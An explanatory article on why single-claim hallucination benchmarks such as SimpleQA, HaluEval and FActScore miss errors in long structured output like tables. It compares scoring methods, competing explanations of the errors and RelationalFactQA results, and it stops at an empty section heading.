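# What single-fact hallucination benchmarks miss in long, structured output

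## What single-claim benchmarks measure

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to requests. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact although it is false, or although the source supplied with the request does not support it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, to mean "confident, plausible falsehoods". Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a fixed rule for scoring the replies, to measure how often models hallucinate.

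Most hallucination benchmarks score one claim at a time. But people also ask models for tables, lists and linked records, where dozens of facts have to be right, complete and consistent with each other. A model's score on single claims may not predict how well it produces this kind of output.

The possible causes of an error depend on where the model gets its facts. In a closed-book task, the model answers from what it learned in training, so an error may mean it never learned the fact. In a search task, it looks for the answer on the web and can find a bad page. In an extraction task, the user supplies a document that contains the answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain an error. A result for one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others.

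### How a model writes

Models read and write text in tokens. Raschka explains in *Next-token prediction* that a token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or whitespace. Training pushes models to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text.

A model writes by using the same ability in a loop. In *Autoregressive text generation*, Raschka illustrates one step with the words "Every effort moves you". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks one token, for example by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If the rule picks a comma, the program adds it to the text and runs the model again on "Every effort moves you,". The loop continues until the model produces a special end-of-text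 token, the output reaches a length limit, or the surrounding application stops it.

When a model writes the last row of a table, its input includes all the earlier rows and any mistakes in them. The generation loop can't change earlier tokens, so the model can only correct a mistake by writing more text. The loop also doesn't count rows, so the table ends when the model generates the end token, even if rows are missing.

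### Claims, cells and ways of counting them

A claim (or atomic claim) is a short statement, such as "Cook County is in Illinois," that gives one piece of information and can be judged true or false on its own. A single-claim benchmark scores each claim or short answer separately, however long the text it came from.

In a table, a record is a row describing one entity, and an attribute is a column, a property that every record must have. A cell holds the value of one attribute in one record. The schema specifies the attributes and the form each takes. The reference table is the correct table, which a scorer compares with the model's.

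Suppose someone asks a model, without search, for the four most populous US counties in the 2020 census, with each one's state and area.

| County | State, reference | State, model | Area in sq mi, reference | Area in sq mi, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | California | California | 4,751 | 4,751 |
| Cook | Illinois | Texas | 1,635 | 1,635 |
| Harris | Texas | (no row) | 1,777 | (no row) |
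| Maricopa | Arizona | Arizona | 9,224 | 8,500 |

The model's three-row table has three faults. It gives Maricopa's area incorrectly as 8,500 and omits Harris. It also lists Cook's state as Texas, a value that belongs in Harris's row. The figures for Los Angeles, Cook and Maricopa, including the incorrect area, come from an example in *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark of tables. Harris County and the other two faults are additions for illustration.

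Precision is the share of what the model stated that is correct. The model filled nine cells (counting the county names) and got seven right, so its precision is 7/9, or 78%. Recall is the share of what it should have stated that it stated correctly. The reference table has twelve cells, so recall is 7/12, or 58%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

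The F1 here is 67%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't easily get a good F1 by returning only the rows most likely to be correct. A model that returned only the Los Angeles row would have 100% precision but 25% recall, giving an F1 of 40%.

Row accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of expected records that the model returned with every cell correct. Here it is 25%, because only the Los Angeles record qualifies. Satriani and colleagues call records "tuples" and call this measure Tuple Similarity.

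These numbers depend on what counts as a match. Satriani and colleagues compute F1 by comparing cell values without regard to rows, so "Texas" would pass because it occurs somewhere in the reference table. They also accept any number within 10% of the right one, and 8,500 is about 8% below 9,224. Under their published rules, all nine cells would pass and precision would be 100%, even though they print one of these errors to illustrate the problem. Row accuracy would still mark Texas as wrong in Cook's row, but it would accept Maricopa's row.

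### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, HaluEval and FActScore are three of the best-known hallucination benchmarks. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are outdated as measures of today's models, so the scores below only show how each method works.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010; the answer is Michio Sugeno. OpenAI tested its own models without browsing (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024), so this is a closed-book task.

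Hired annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time and a web page to support it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so the writer would have to ask for the city or the company. The annotators also looked at four replies from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This filter makes the questions hard, so a model's error rate on them is not its error rate in ordinary use.

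A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped questions on which the two disagreed. In a further check on 1,000 questions, a third annotator's answers matched 94.4% of the time. After reading the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty.

Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that hedges by naming the right footballer and adding that another man may have scored too is marked incorrect. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model got right, and "correct given attempted" is the share it got right among those it tried to answer. Wei and colleagues liken these percentages to recall and precision, and take their harmonic mean as an F-score. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all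 questions right and declined to answer 35.0%, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and declined 1.0%. Their F-scores were much closer, at 35.0 and 38.4, because Claude was right more often when it did answer.

The SimpleQA paper points out a loophole in the F-score. A model that gets under half the questions right can raise its expected score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The paper's alternative gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and minus *p* points for an error. With *p* = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and no model in the paper was. Kalai and colleagues note that people often report plain accuracy as the main SimpleQA result, which its creators did not intend, and accuracy rewards guessing however unsure the model is.

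"Overall correct" is recall only over a list of questions that someone else wrote, each of which names the thing it asks about. It doesn't measure whether a model would include that thing in a list it produced itself. Wei and colleagues describe the link between short correct answers and long factual ones as an open research question.

### HaluEval

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mostly tests whether a model can tell if a finished text contains a hallucination. Its 35,000 samples include 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue based on known facts and summaries of news articles. The other 5,000 are ChatGPT replies to general requests.

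ChatGPT also wrote the false texts for the first 30,000. For each question, it received the right answer, some background knowledge and an instruction to write a plausible wrong answer at most about five words longer than the right one. In a worked example in the instruction, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT produced two false versions using two styles of prompting, then picked the more plausible one to make the test harder.

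The model being tested sees either the correct text or the false one, chosen at random, and must reply "Yes" or "No". Its score is the share of replies that match the label, so random guessing gets about 50%. ChatGPT scored 62.59% on question answering and 58.53% on summaries. When Li and colleagues added relevant facts from Wikipedia, its question-answering score rose to 76.83%.

These tasks measure whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which is how Li and colleagues describe their benchmark. The model under test writes only one word, so it can score well and still hallucinate freely in its own prose. It is also unclear how much fact-checking a good score requires. *The Illusion of Progress (2025)* reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, both in HaluEval and in its own data, and that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more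 elaborate methods do.

The 5,000 ChatGPT replies are relevant to writing. Three people labelled each reply, and by majority vote 977 of them (19.5%) contained hallucinations. This is not an estimate of ChatGPT's general rate at the time, because the team selected requests they expected to produce more hallucinations. They sampled three replies to each of 52,000 requests and kept the requests whose replies agreed least.

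Some of ChatGPT's replies were short pieces of structured output. Li and colleagues print one that lists five important dates in American history. It dates the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, but according to the source they retrieved, most of the signing took place on August 2. The labellers mark the false words, but the score uses only a single "Yes" for the whole reply, the same label that a list with five wrong dates would get.

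### FActScore

*FActScore* evaluates fairly long text that the model wrote itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from very famous to very obscure, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

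For a biography *y* and a knowledge source *C*, here Wikipedia, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not decline to answer. This is precision. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, both closed-book. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%, but that is a search task and not a like-for-like comparison.

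The label "irrelevant" often goes to a claim that depends on an earlier false one. If a biography wrongly says someone appeared in a television programme, the further claim that the programme is a television show doesn't belong in the biography, even if it is true. Such claims still count in the denominator. ChatGPT's published shares are 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, and its score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of all three.

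A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found support for three of them.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic version that retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and has a language model judge each claim. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. One variant came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT because the claims it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected largely cancelled out, but its F1 for identifying unsupported claims was 70.5%. That is good enough for ranking models, but less useful for finding which cell in a table is wrong.

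FActScore scores each claim separately, but the biographies it scored averaged between about 110 and 155 words and contained 26 to 41 claims each. It is still often grouped with tests of isolated facts. Satriani and colleagues, for example, place it, along with variants of HaluEval, in the context of "single-statement claims", which is wrong as a description of the texts. Three limits follow from the scoring formula.

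FActScore does not measure recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores well because nearly everything in it is true, though it never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Lage and Ostermann (2025), who rebuilt the method with openly available models in *OpenFActScore*, also describe it as precision-based. The released software partly addresses this with a default penalty for texts with fewer than ten claims, according to its documentation as copied on ecosyste.ms. The penalty discourages very short answers but does not check for any particular fact. A later benchmark, LongFact, adds a form of recall.

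Every claim also has the same weight, so getting the subject's profession wrong lowers the score as much as getting the year of a minor award wrong. Min and colleagues state this as an assumption of the method, and it may be tolerable for a biography. It is riskier for a table, where an error in the name that identifies a row can invalidate every other cell in that row.

The score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Thirty claims with ten errors score 67% whether the errors are all in one paragraph or spread evenly over the text. In a table of ten records with three attributes each, ten errors could affect as few as four rows or all ten.

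### The difference in scale

Satriani and colleagues compared the size of the expected answers in several closed-book benchmarks. A SimpleQA answer averages 4.20 tokens, while a reference table in RelationalFactQA averages 357.09, or 85 times as many. These tables average 26.9 rows, 5.3 attributes and 135.5 cells, and the largest has 904 rows.

That comparison leaves out FActScore's biographies, which contain 26 to 41 claims each and would fall somewhere in between. They also differ from tables in how the facts are chosen. A biography prompt leaves that choice to the model, which can omit an uncertain date of birth and write about something else, and this may well raise its precision. A table's schema removes the choice because a column for area requires an area in every row, including rows for counties whose area the model has barely learned.

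### The county table under each method

SimpleQA's method would turn the county table into separate questions. "What is the area of Maricopa County?" would catch the wrong area only if the model made the same mistake when asked that question alone. In the example from Satriani and colleagues, it did not repeat the mistake and answered 9,224. The misplaced Texas is harder still to reproduce, because when the model is asked only about Cook County, there is no neighbouring row for the value to come from. The omission of Harris County cannot show up at all, because any question about the county has to name it.

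Under HaluEval's method, a second model would see the request and the finished table and say whether the table contains a hallucination. The score would belong to this second model, not to the one that wrote the table. The right verdict is "Yes", and it would be the same if the table had only the wrong area or only the misplaced state. If the missing county were the only fault, the right verdict would probably be "No", because HaluEval's instructions don't list omission as a kind of hallucination. The instructions for question answering list factual contradictions, misread questions, answers that are too general or too specific, and faulty inferences, though a judge might stretch "misread question" to cover an omission. Those for dialogue and summaries list swapped entities and unsupported or contradictory statements.

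FActScore's method comes closest. It would break the table into six claims, a state and an area for each of three counties, and Wikipedia would support four of them, for a score of 67%. The two wrong cells lower the score equally. But "Cook County is in Texas" is scored as an ordinary false claim, with no record that the value was right but in the wrong row. The absence of Harris County doesn't count as an error. If the model had also dropped Cook and Maricopa, its score would have risen to 100%. The released software's penalty for short texts would lower both scores, since each table yields fewer than ten claims, but adding four true claims about Los Angeles County would remove the penalty from the three-row table, even with Harris still missing.

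## Three explanations of errors in long structured output

The county table has a wrong area, a misplaced state and a missing row, but the table alone doesn't show what caused them. Errors like these have three main explanations, all of which mainly concern closed-book tasks. According to the assembly explanation, putting many facts together is a separate ability, which a model can lack even when it has the facts. According to the propagation explanation, earlier mistakes in the same output cause later ones. According to the ordinary-error explanation, long output fails in the same ways as short output and differs only in having harder facts and stricter scoring.

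### The assembly explanation

Satriani and colleagues base their argument on errors like the one in Maricopa's area. The model gave the right figure when asked for it alone, so they look for the fault in how it produces the table rather than in its knowledge. They call table retrieval "a distinct capability with unique failure modes" and argue that models hold plenty of factual fragments but can't reliably combine them.

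Filling in a table cell demands more of the model than answering a single question. The model has to keep track of which county the row is about, which column comes next, which counties it has already listed and what conditions the user set. Satriani and colleagues suggest that this strains the model's effective "working memory", or its attention to all the constraints at once, and that extra rows and extra columns strain it in different ways. This is an analogy, and they don't identify a mechanism.

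ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, get closer to one. They put the same factual question to a model alone and inside a longer request for five related facts. If both answers are wrong, they infer a gap in the model's knowledge. If only one is right, they infer that the model has the fact but doesn't retrieve it consistently. In their view, handling several requests creates a cumulative load that makes each further fact harder to retrieve.

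They also examined which internal components of some small models mattered most to each answer. Those components overlapped more between the two formats when the model got the fact right in both than when it got it right in only one. They conclude that a long answer can change which components the model uses to retrieve a fact. This evidence is correlational. The long answers were also prose, so applying the finding to tables is an extrapolation.

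Work on single questions also supports the idea that models store facts they can't always retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the passage that originally led up to that fact. They count the fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. The direction matters because a model may know where Oasis played its first gig and still fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Retrieval therefore depends on the surrounding text. In a long table, the text before a cell is mostly rows about other counties, and it may look little like an article about Maricopa.

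But Calderon and colleagues find these failures on single questions. The assembly explanation is more than a special case of sensitivity to wording only if retrieval gets worse as more facts are requested together.

### The propagation explanation

Because a model continues from its own text, one mistake can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. The number is prime, but checking this takes several steps of calculation, and GPT-4 answered "No" before doing any of them. It then justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

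The model can reject the false factorisation, so a gap in knowledge doesn't explain it. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training, which teaches models to write continuations consistent with the preceding text. After wrongly answering "No", a model can stay consistent by giving a false factorisation of 13 but not by making a true statement about it. They conjecture that the same thing happens in open-ended text.

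This argument is harder to apply to tables because the content of one cell is rarely a reason for the content of another. Putting Cook County in Texas gives the model no reason to get Maricopa County's area wrong. Commitment to earlier output should matter most where one cell determines what others must contain. For instance, a model that wrote the wrong county name might fill the rest of the row with facts about that county, and one that gave the first area in square kilometres might continue in that unit.

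*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes a broader version, called self-conditioning, that doesn't need a logical link between the errors. A model learns to predict the likely continuation of a text, and more errors are a likely continuation of a text full of errors. This version suits tables better. However, in the paper's experiments the model is given all the facts it needs and has to keep a running total, so they test whether it can carry out many steps, not whether it can remember facts. The paper also reports that models that reason before answering largely avoid the effect.

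Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, offers the most ambitious explanation and argues against the view that hallucination is just a gap in knowledge. When no candidate for a fact is clearly most likely, the model spreads probability over several tokens, and the decoding rule picks one. That guess becomes a fixed premise for the rest of the text. The next few words may be easy to predict from it, so the model's uncertainty soon returns to normal even when the guess is false.

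To measure this, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For a candidate token *x*, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M and p_O are the probabilities that the model and the oracle give to *x* after the same preceding text. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

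The average of δ is the "bias", a general gap between the two models. The variance of δ is the "risk", which is high when some of the model's candidate tokens are much further from the oracle than others. Drawing a token turns risk into bias, because the model must continue from whichever candidate it drew.

Chakrabarti argues that larger models have smaller gaps in knowledge, but that each error they make raises the chance of another by more than in smaller models. If so, a larger model could do better on single questions while its long answers deteriorate faster from start to finish. The argument covers English prose written from memory and excludes text based on a supplied source. The oracle is itself a language model, so δ measures disagreement with it rather than falsehood. Chakrabarti checks for falsehood separately by web search.

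### The ordinary-error explanation

A simpler explanation may be that a longer answer includes facts the model never learned well. A model can write a short biography using only the facts it recalls most reliably, but a longer one requires details it recalls less reliably. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this facts exhaustion in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They compare it with two other explanations, error propagation and the difficulty of working with a long preceding text, and conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause.

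One of their examples is less clear than they suggest. They print two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, and the longer one adds the false detail that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. But the shorter one gives February 2010 as the start of his term there. The model apparently gave the correct date in the short version and a wrong one in the long version, which fits the assembly explanation at least as well.

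The rows and columns requested in a table determine how soon the model reaches unfamiliar facts. In a table of counties, each new column can require facts less widely reported than a county's state, and a longer list has to include more obscure counties. Accuracy can therefore fall as tables grow even if the model has no special difficulty with tables.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, offer recent support. They asked models for lists of three to ten items, first from memory and then with the relevant Wikipedia page supplied. Supplying the page removed most of the shortfall for the strongest models. They conclude that knowledge is the main bottleneck, that arranging facts into the requested structure is a smaller one, and that list length has only a modest effect. This is good evidence against the idea that strong models mainly struggle to arrange facts, but weaker evidence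 against the assembly explanation as a whole, because a supplied page helps both with facts the model never stored and with facts it stored but couldn't retrieve.

The ordinary-error explanation also involves scoring. If errors are independent, a row's chance of being fully correct is the product of its cells' chances of being correct, so a model can have decent cell accuracy and poor row accuracy without any new kind of failure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 in the debate over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They argued that all-or-nothing scores can produce such jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

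The multiplication argument is weakest where it assumes that errors are independent. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute a well-known version of the argument, which they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In that version, every token has the same independent chance of being wrong, so long outputs are almost certain to fail. They argue that errors cluster and that a small share of tokens carries most of the risk. Their alternative combines other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark. In tables, clustering would reduce the multiplication effect but not remove it, because the same number of wrong cells affects fewer rows when several are in the same row.

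If the ordinary-error explanation is right, better-chosen single-fact questions would reveal the same weakness as a table. A SimpleQA question about an award tells us little about how accurately a model recalls county areas, but asking about every cell separately would measure cell accuracy, and multiplying the cell accuracies would give a good estimate of row accuracy. If the assembly or propagation explanation is right, even a perfect set of single questions would overestimate the model's reliability in long output.

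### Where the explanations are compatible

Propagation doesn't explain where the first error comes from. It could occur because the model never learned a fact, or because it failed to retrieve one it had learned. ul Islam and colleagues report signs of both growing load and runs of errors, and see them as working together.

Strict scoring also lowers row accuracy, whatever the cause of the wrong cells. Even exhaustion and failed retrieval are hard to distinguish. Calderon and colleagues argue that strong models have often stored rare facts but have trouble retrieving them, so a model that seems to be running out of facts may have more stored that it can't easily retrieve.

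The three explanations conflict mainly over whether a given cell is more likely to be wrong in a long table than on its own. The ordinary-error explanation predicts no difference apart from effects of wording, while the other two require the cell to be more error-prone in the table. In an extraction task, facts exhaustion can't cause the errors, but poor assembly and propagation still could.

### Four tests

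The table sets out what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of errors.

| Test | Assembly | Propagation | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a wrong cell again by itself | Usually right | Usually right if the cell came after other errors; no prediction for the first error | Usually wrong |
| Plant an error early in the table | Little effect on later cells | Later cells get worse, especially with many planted errors | Little effect on later cells |
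| Add records whose facts are equally well known | Cell accuracy falls | Cell accuracy falls once errors appear, but holds if someone corrects them as the table grows | Cell accuracy holds, though fewer whole tables are perfect |
| Compare row accuracy with the product of cell accuracies, measured by asking for each cell alone | Below the product | Below the product, mainly in rows that follow an error | Close to the product, or above it if errors cluster in obscure records |

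Asking for a cell again on its own doesn't separate assembly from propagation, and the result can mislead even as a test of ordinary errors. Suppose a model is so unsure of a county's area that small changes in wording decide whether it gets it right. When asked for such cells alone, it will get some of the table's wrong cells right, but it will also get about as many of the right ones wrong. The assembly explanation requires that many more facts be wrong only in the table than wrong only when asked alone. The test should also use several wordings, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

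Planting errors is the best way to isolate error propagation. Sinha and colleagues compare histories of the same length that contain different shares of errors, which separates the effect of the errors from the effect of length. In a table, the choice of which cell to change also matters, because a false county name affects its row much more than a false area does.

The hard part of adding records is making sure that the model can recall all the facts equally well. A county's fame is a poor measure of this, because a model may always get a famous county's state right but rarely its area. The experimenter would have to ask about each cell on its own and measure how reliably the model answers.

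The last comparison should use cell accuracies measured with single questions. Accuracies taken from the table already reflect any loss the table caused, so using them shows only whether errors cluster in the same rows, which either propagation or a few obscure counties could cause. The comparison should also leave out missing records, which lower row accuracy without producing a wrong cell, and count a value as wrong if it belongs in another row.

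### A separate dispute over measurement

Researchers also disagree about what a score for long output should count. Some think checking every claim is enough. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) calls this family of methods, which includes FActScore, "decompose-then-verify", and cites a strict version that counts the whole as true only if every part is true. These methods can show exactly where an error is, and they also catch misplaced values as long as each claim names its subject.

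Some claims can't be checked until their subject is identified. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't name the film. Their scoring method rewrites such claims to stand alone before searching for evidence. *TriQua* (2026) addresses a similar problem by attaching qualifiers to claims, so that splitting a text loses less context.

The opposing view is that a score must also cover relations between claims and missing content. If the county table had no wrong cells but still lacked Harris, every claim in it would be true, but a reader who had asked for the most populous counties in order would conclude that Maricopa is third, when it is fourth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that a logically sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than it states. The survey also found no criterion in the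 work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth.

Scoring missing content takes more work than checking a claim, because someone must first establish the complete answer rather than just find a source that covers the claim. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran do this by writing a reference list for every question. Their program pairs each item in the model's list with at most one reference item, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total overlap in wording, and a language model then judges each pair. They argue that a judge that sees the whole list at once tends to approve it if most items look plausible, and so overlooks false or missing ones.

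Explaining why errors occur doesn't commit a researcher to a particular way of measuring them. Zhao and colleagues attribute errors to facts exhaustion but call for scores that reflect coverage as well as precision. Ul Islam and colleagues think long answers interfere with retrieval, yet they mark each of the five answers separately.

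## Facts a model gives correctly alone and wrongly in a longer answer

If putting many facts together is a separate ability, models should often get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked for it alone. Two closed-book studies from 2025 looked for this pattern, Satriani and colleagues in tables and ul Islam and colleagues in short texts that each had to answer five questions. Newer models have overtaken the ones they tested, so the gap in accuracy between short and long answers matters more than the scores.

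### How RelationalFactQA works

Each of RelationalFactQA's 696 questions is written in both ordinary English and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Satriani and colleagues adapted 29% of them from three existing collections of database queries, keeping only stable facts about subjects that Wikipedia covers. A program generated the other 71% from YAGO, a large database of general facts. Nearly all the questions set a condition, such as that the people listed must be American and born in 1937.

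The tables average 27 rows because a few are very long. At least a quarter have only one row, and about three quarters have eight or fewer. For most questions, row accuracy therefore depends on a few rows, and for a one-row table it can only be 0 or 1.

Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B, answered every question in three ways: from an English prompt, from an SQL query, and by a step-by-step method that Satriani and colleagues call "chain of thought". In this method, the model fills in a base table and ordinary software does the rest of the query, whereas the term usually means that a model writes out its reasoning. After each reply, a program prompted the model for more rows until it returned none, so a model that stopped early could continue.

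The benchmark's two scores are F1 over individual cells and row accuracy. Besides the 10% tolerance for numbers, the scorer ignores accents and capital letters. It also accepts small spelling differences, up to 10% of the length of the expected text. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Model | English: cell F1 | English: row accuracy | SQL: cell F1 | SQL: row accuracy | Step by step: cell F1 | Step by step: row accuracy |
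|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.346 | 0.042 | 0.477 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.620 | 0.155 | 0.677 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.595 | 0.185 | 0.651 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.096 | 0.693 | 0.174 |

GPT-4.1 achieved the highest row accuracy of any model and method, 0.247, with replies that had a cell F1 of 0.654. The abstract's statement that models do not exceed "25% factual accuracy" is based on that row accuracy, but it sounds as if three quarters of the facts were wrong.

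The step-by-step method raised cell F1 for all nine models but lowered GPT-4.1's row accuracy from 0.247 to 0.174, probably in part because the software could not combine two tables. On the 67 questions that require combining tables, GPT-4.1's average of the two scores fell from 0.461 to 0.091. The prompt's wording may also have hurt, because it resembles SQL and GPT-4.1 did badly with SQL. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model recalls the right values and then puts them in the wrong rows, though that may happen too.

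### The fall from 1.0 to 0.2

The argument that tables are especially difficult relies less on these scores than on two smaller experiments. In one, the model got Maricopa County's area wrong only in the table. For the other, Satriani and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy on a single attribute, such as a county's state, falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of requested attributes rises from one to fifty, regardless of the attribute's position in the table.

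The benchmark's own tables have at most nine attributes, but the paper's appendix describes an experiment with a 57-attribute table of the 23 footballers in Italy's squad at the 2016 European Championship. The attributes are surname, date of birth, shirt number, and six facts (such as club and goals) for each of nine seasons. Satriani and colleagues asked for the surname alone, then added one attribute at a time, and scored only the surname column. GPT-4.1's F1 on surnames fell from 1.0 to 0.516 when they asked for 53 attributes.

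That is a large fall, but not to 0.2. The appendix mentions similar trends in other models, so the lower figure may belong to one of them, but it doesn't identify which. The appendix also contradicts the introduction on the effect of position. When the team moved the surname column from first to last among 30 attributes, accuracy was highest in first place and fell towards the middle.

The figure of 0.516 suggests what went wrong. F1 is twice the number of correct surnames, divided by the number returned plus the 23 expected. If GPT-4.1 returned eight players and named all of them correctly, its F1 would be

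2 × 8 / (8 + 23) = 0.516

The only other whole numbers that give this result are 16 correct surnames out of 39 returned, which is much less likely for a squad of 23. So the model probably left out 15 players rather than forgetting or garbling any surnames. A table of 23 players with 53 attributes has 1,219 cells, and Satriani and colleagues mention that replies sometimes hit the output length limit and broke off. Whether GPT-4.1 hit that limit or stopped on its own, the experiment seems to measure missing rows rather than failed recall of the surnames.

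The effect of position may also have a simple cause. When the surname is in fifteenth place, which few people would choose when designing a table, the model has to write a club and a number of goals before it has named the player, instead of after, as it does when the surname comes first.

Satriani and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they asked a model for every county and its state. The results were near-perfect across 3,246 rows. When they added a column for area, the model returned 51 rows. Only three of these paired county and state incorrectly, so nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing counties.

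The new column had wrong areas in 40 of the 51 rows. These errors matter most for the assembly explanation because Satriani and colleagues write that the model gave the correct values when they asked for them separately. But they print only the Maricopa example and don't report how many of the 40 they asked for again. If the model got 35 of the 40 right alone, that would be strong evidence that most of the errors arose while it was writing the table, but if it got only five right, most would be due to missing knowledge.

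### Table size or choosing the records

Ten of the 696 questions ask for a whole table with no filter. On these, GPT-4.1's average of cell F1 and row accuracy was 0.845 with English questions and 0.995 with the step-by-step method. The second score requires a row accuracy of at least 0.99, so the model wrote these tables almost perfectly. The scores fell to 0.466 and 0.453 when the question filtered records by a text value, and to 0.390 and 0.382 when it filtered them by a number.

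Other models show a similar gap. On English questions, Qwen3 235B averaged 0.787 without a filter and between 0.414 and 0.420 with one, while Llama 3.3 fell from 0.599 to between 0.365 and 0.383. Ten questions is a small sample, and they may happen to concern small or famous tables. Still, the gap is larger than most differences between models, and it suggests that choosing the records may matter as much as the size of the table.

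Listing Americans born in 1937 from memory is demanding because a model has to generate candidates, recall each one's birth year and leave out those born in other years. GPT-4.1 sometimes instead listed several people of the right nationality and gave 1937 as the birth year for all of them. Asked about one of them alone, it might well give the right year. This would look like the Maricopa error, but the cause would be the condition in the question rather than the number of cells.

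*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in plain lists. In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born. In the paper's method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and revises the draft. On 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city, the method raised the precision of Llama 65B from 17% to as much as 36%. Most of the gain came from deletions. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, and from 0.59 right names to 0.38.

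This is evidence that models hold facts they don't use when writing a list, but the two tasks also differ in direction. The list goes from a city to people born there, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" goes from a person to a city. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can recall a fact in one direction and fail in the other, so the single question may be easier because of its direction rather than because it stands alone.

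In the benchmark, wider tables don't clearly make individual cells less accurate. Row accuracy generally falls once a table has more than three attributes, but Satriani and colleagues report that cell F1 tends to stay level or rise. This is roughly what would happen if each cell were as reliable as before and wider rows had more cells that could be wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because cell F1 also gives credit for values in the wrong row.

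Satriani and colleagues also read 100 questions on which GPT-4.1 scored less than perfectly with all three methods, and labelled what went wrong, sometimes with several labels per question. In 43 cases the scorer had rejected an equivalent answer, such as "USA" for "United States of America". In 41 the model had misread a column. For example, when asked for the "origin" of hydrogen, it gave the Greek roots of the name, while the reference table had "primordial". The answer was missing rows in 30 cases and had rows that didn't belong in 13.

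None of the published categories covers what happened with Maricopa, where the model understood the column but gave a plainly wrong value. The most common faults would also occur in other formats. A model that takes "origin" to mean the history of a word will probably do so in a single question as well, and a scorer that rejects "USA" in a table will reject it anywhere. Much of what the benchmark counts as failure therefore has little to do with recalling facts, either alone or together.

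### Five questions at a time

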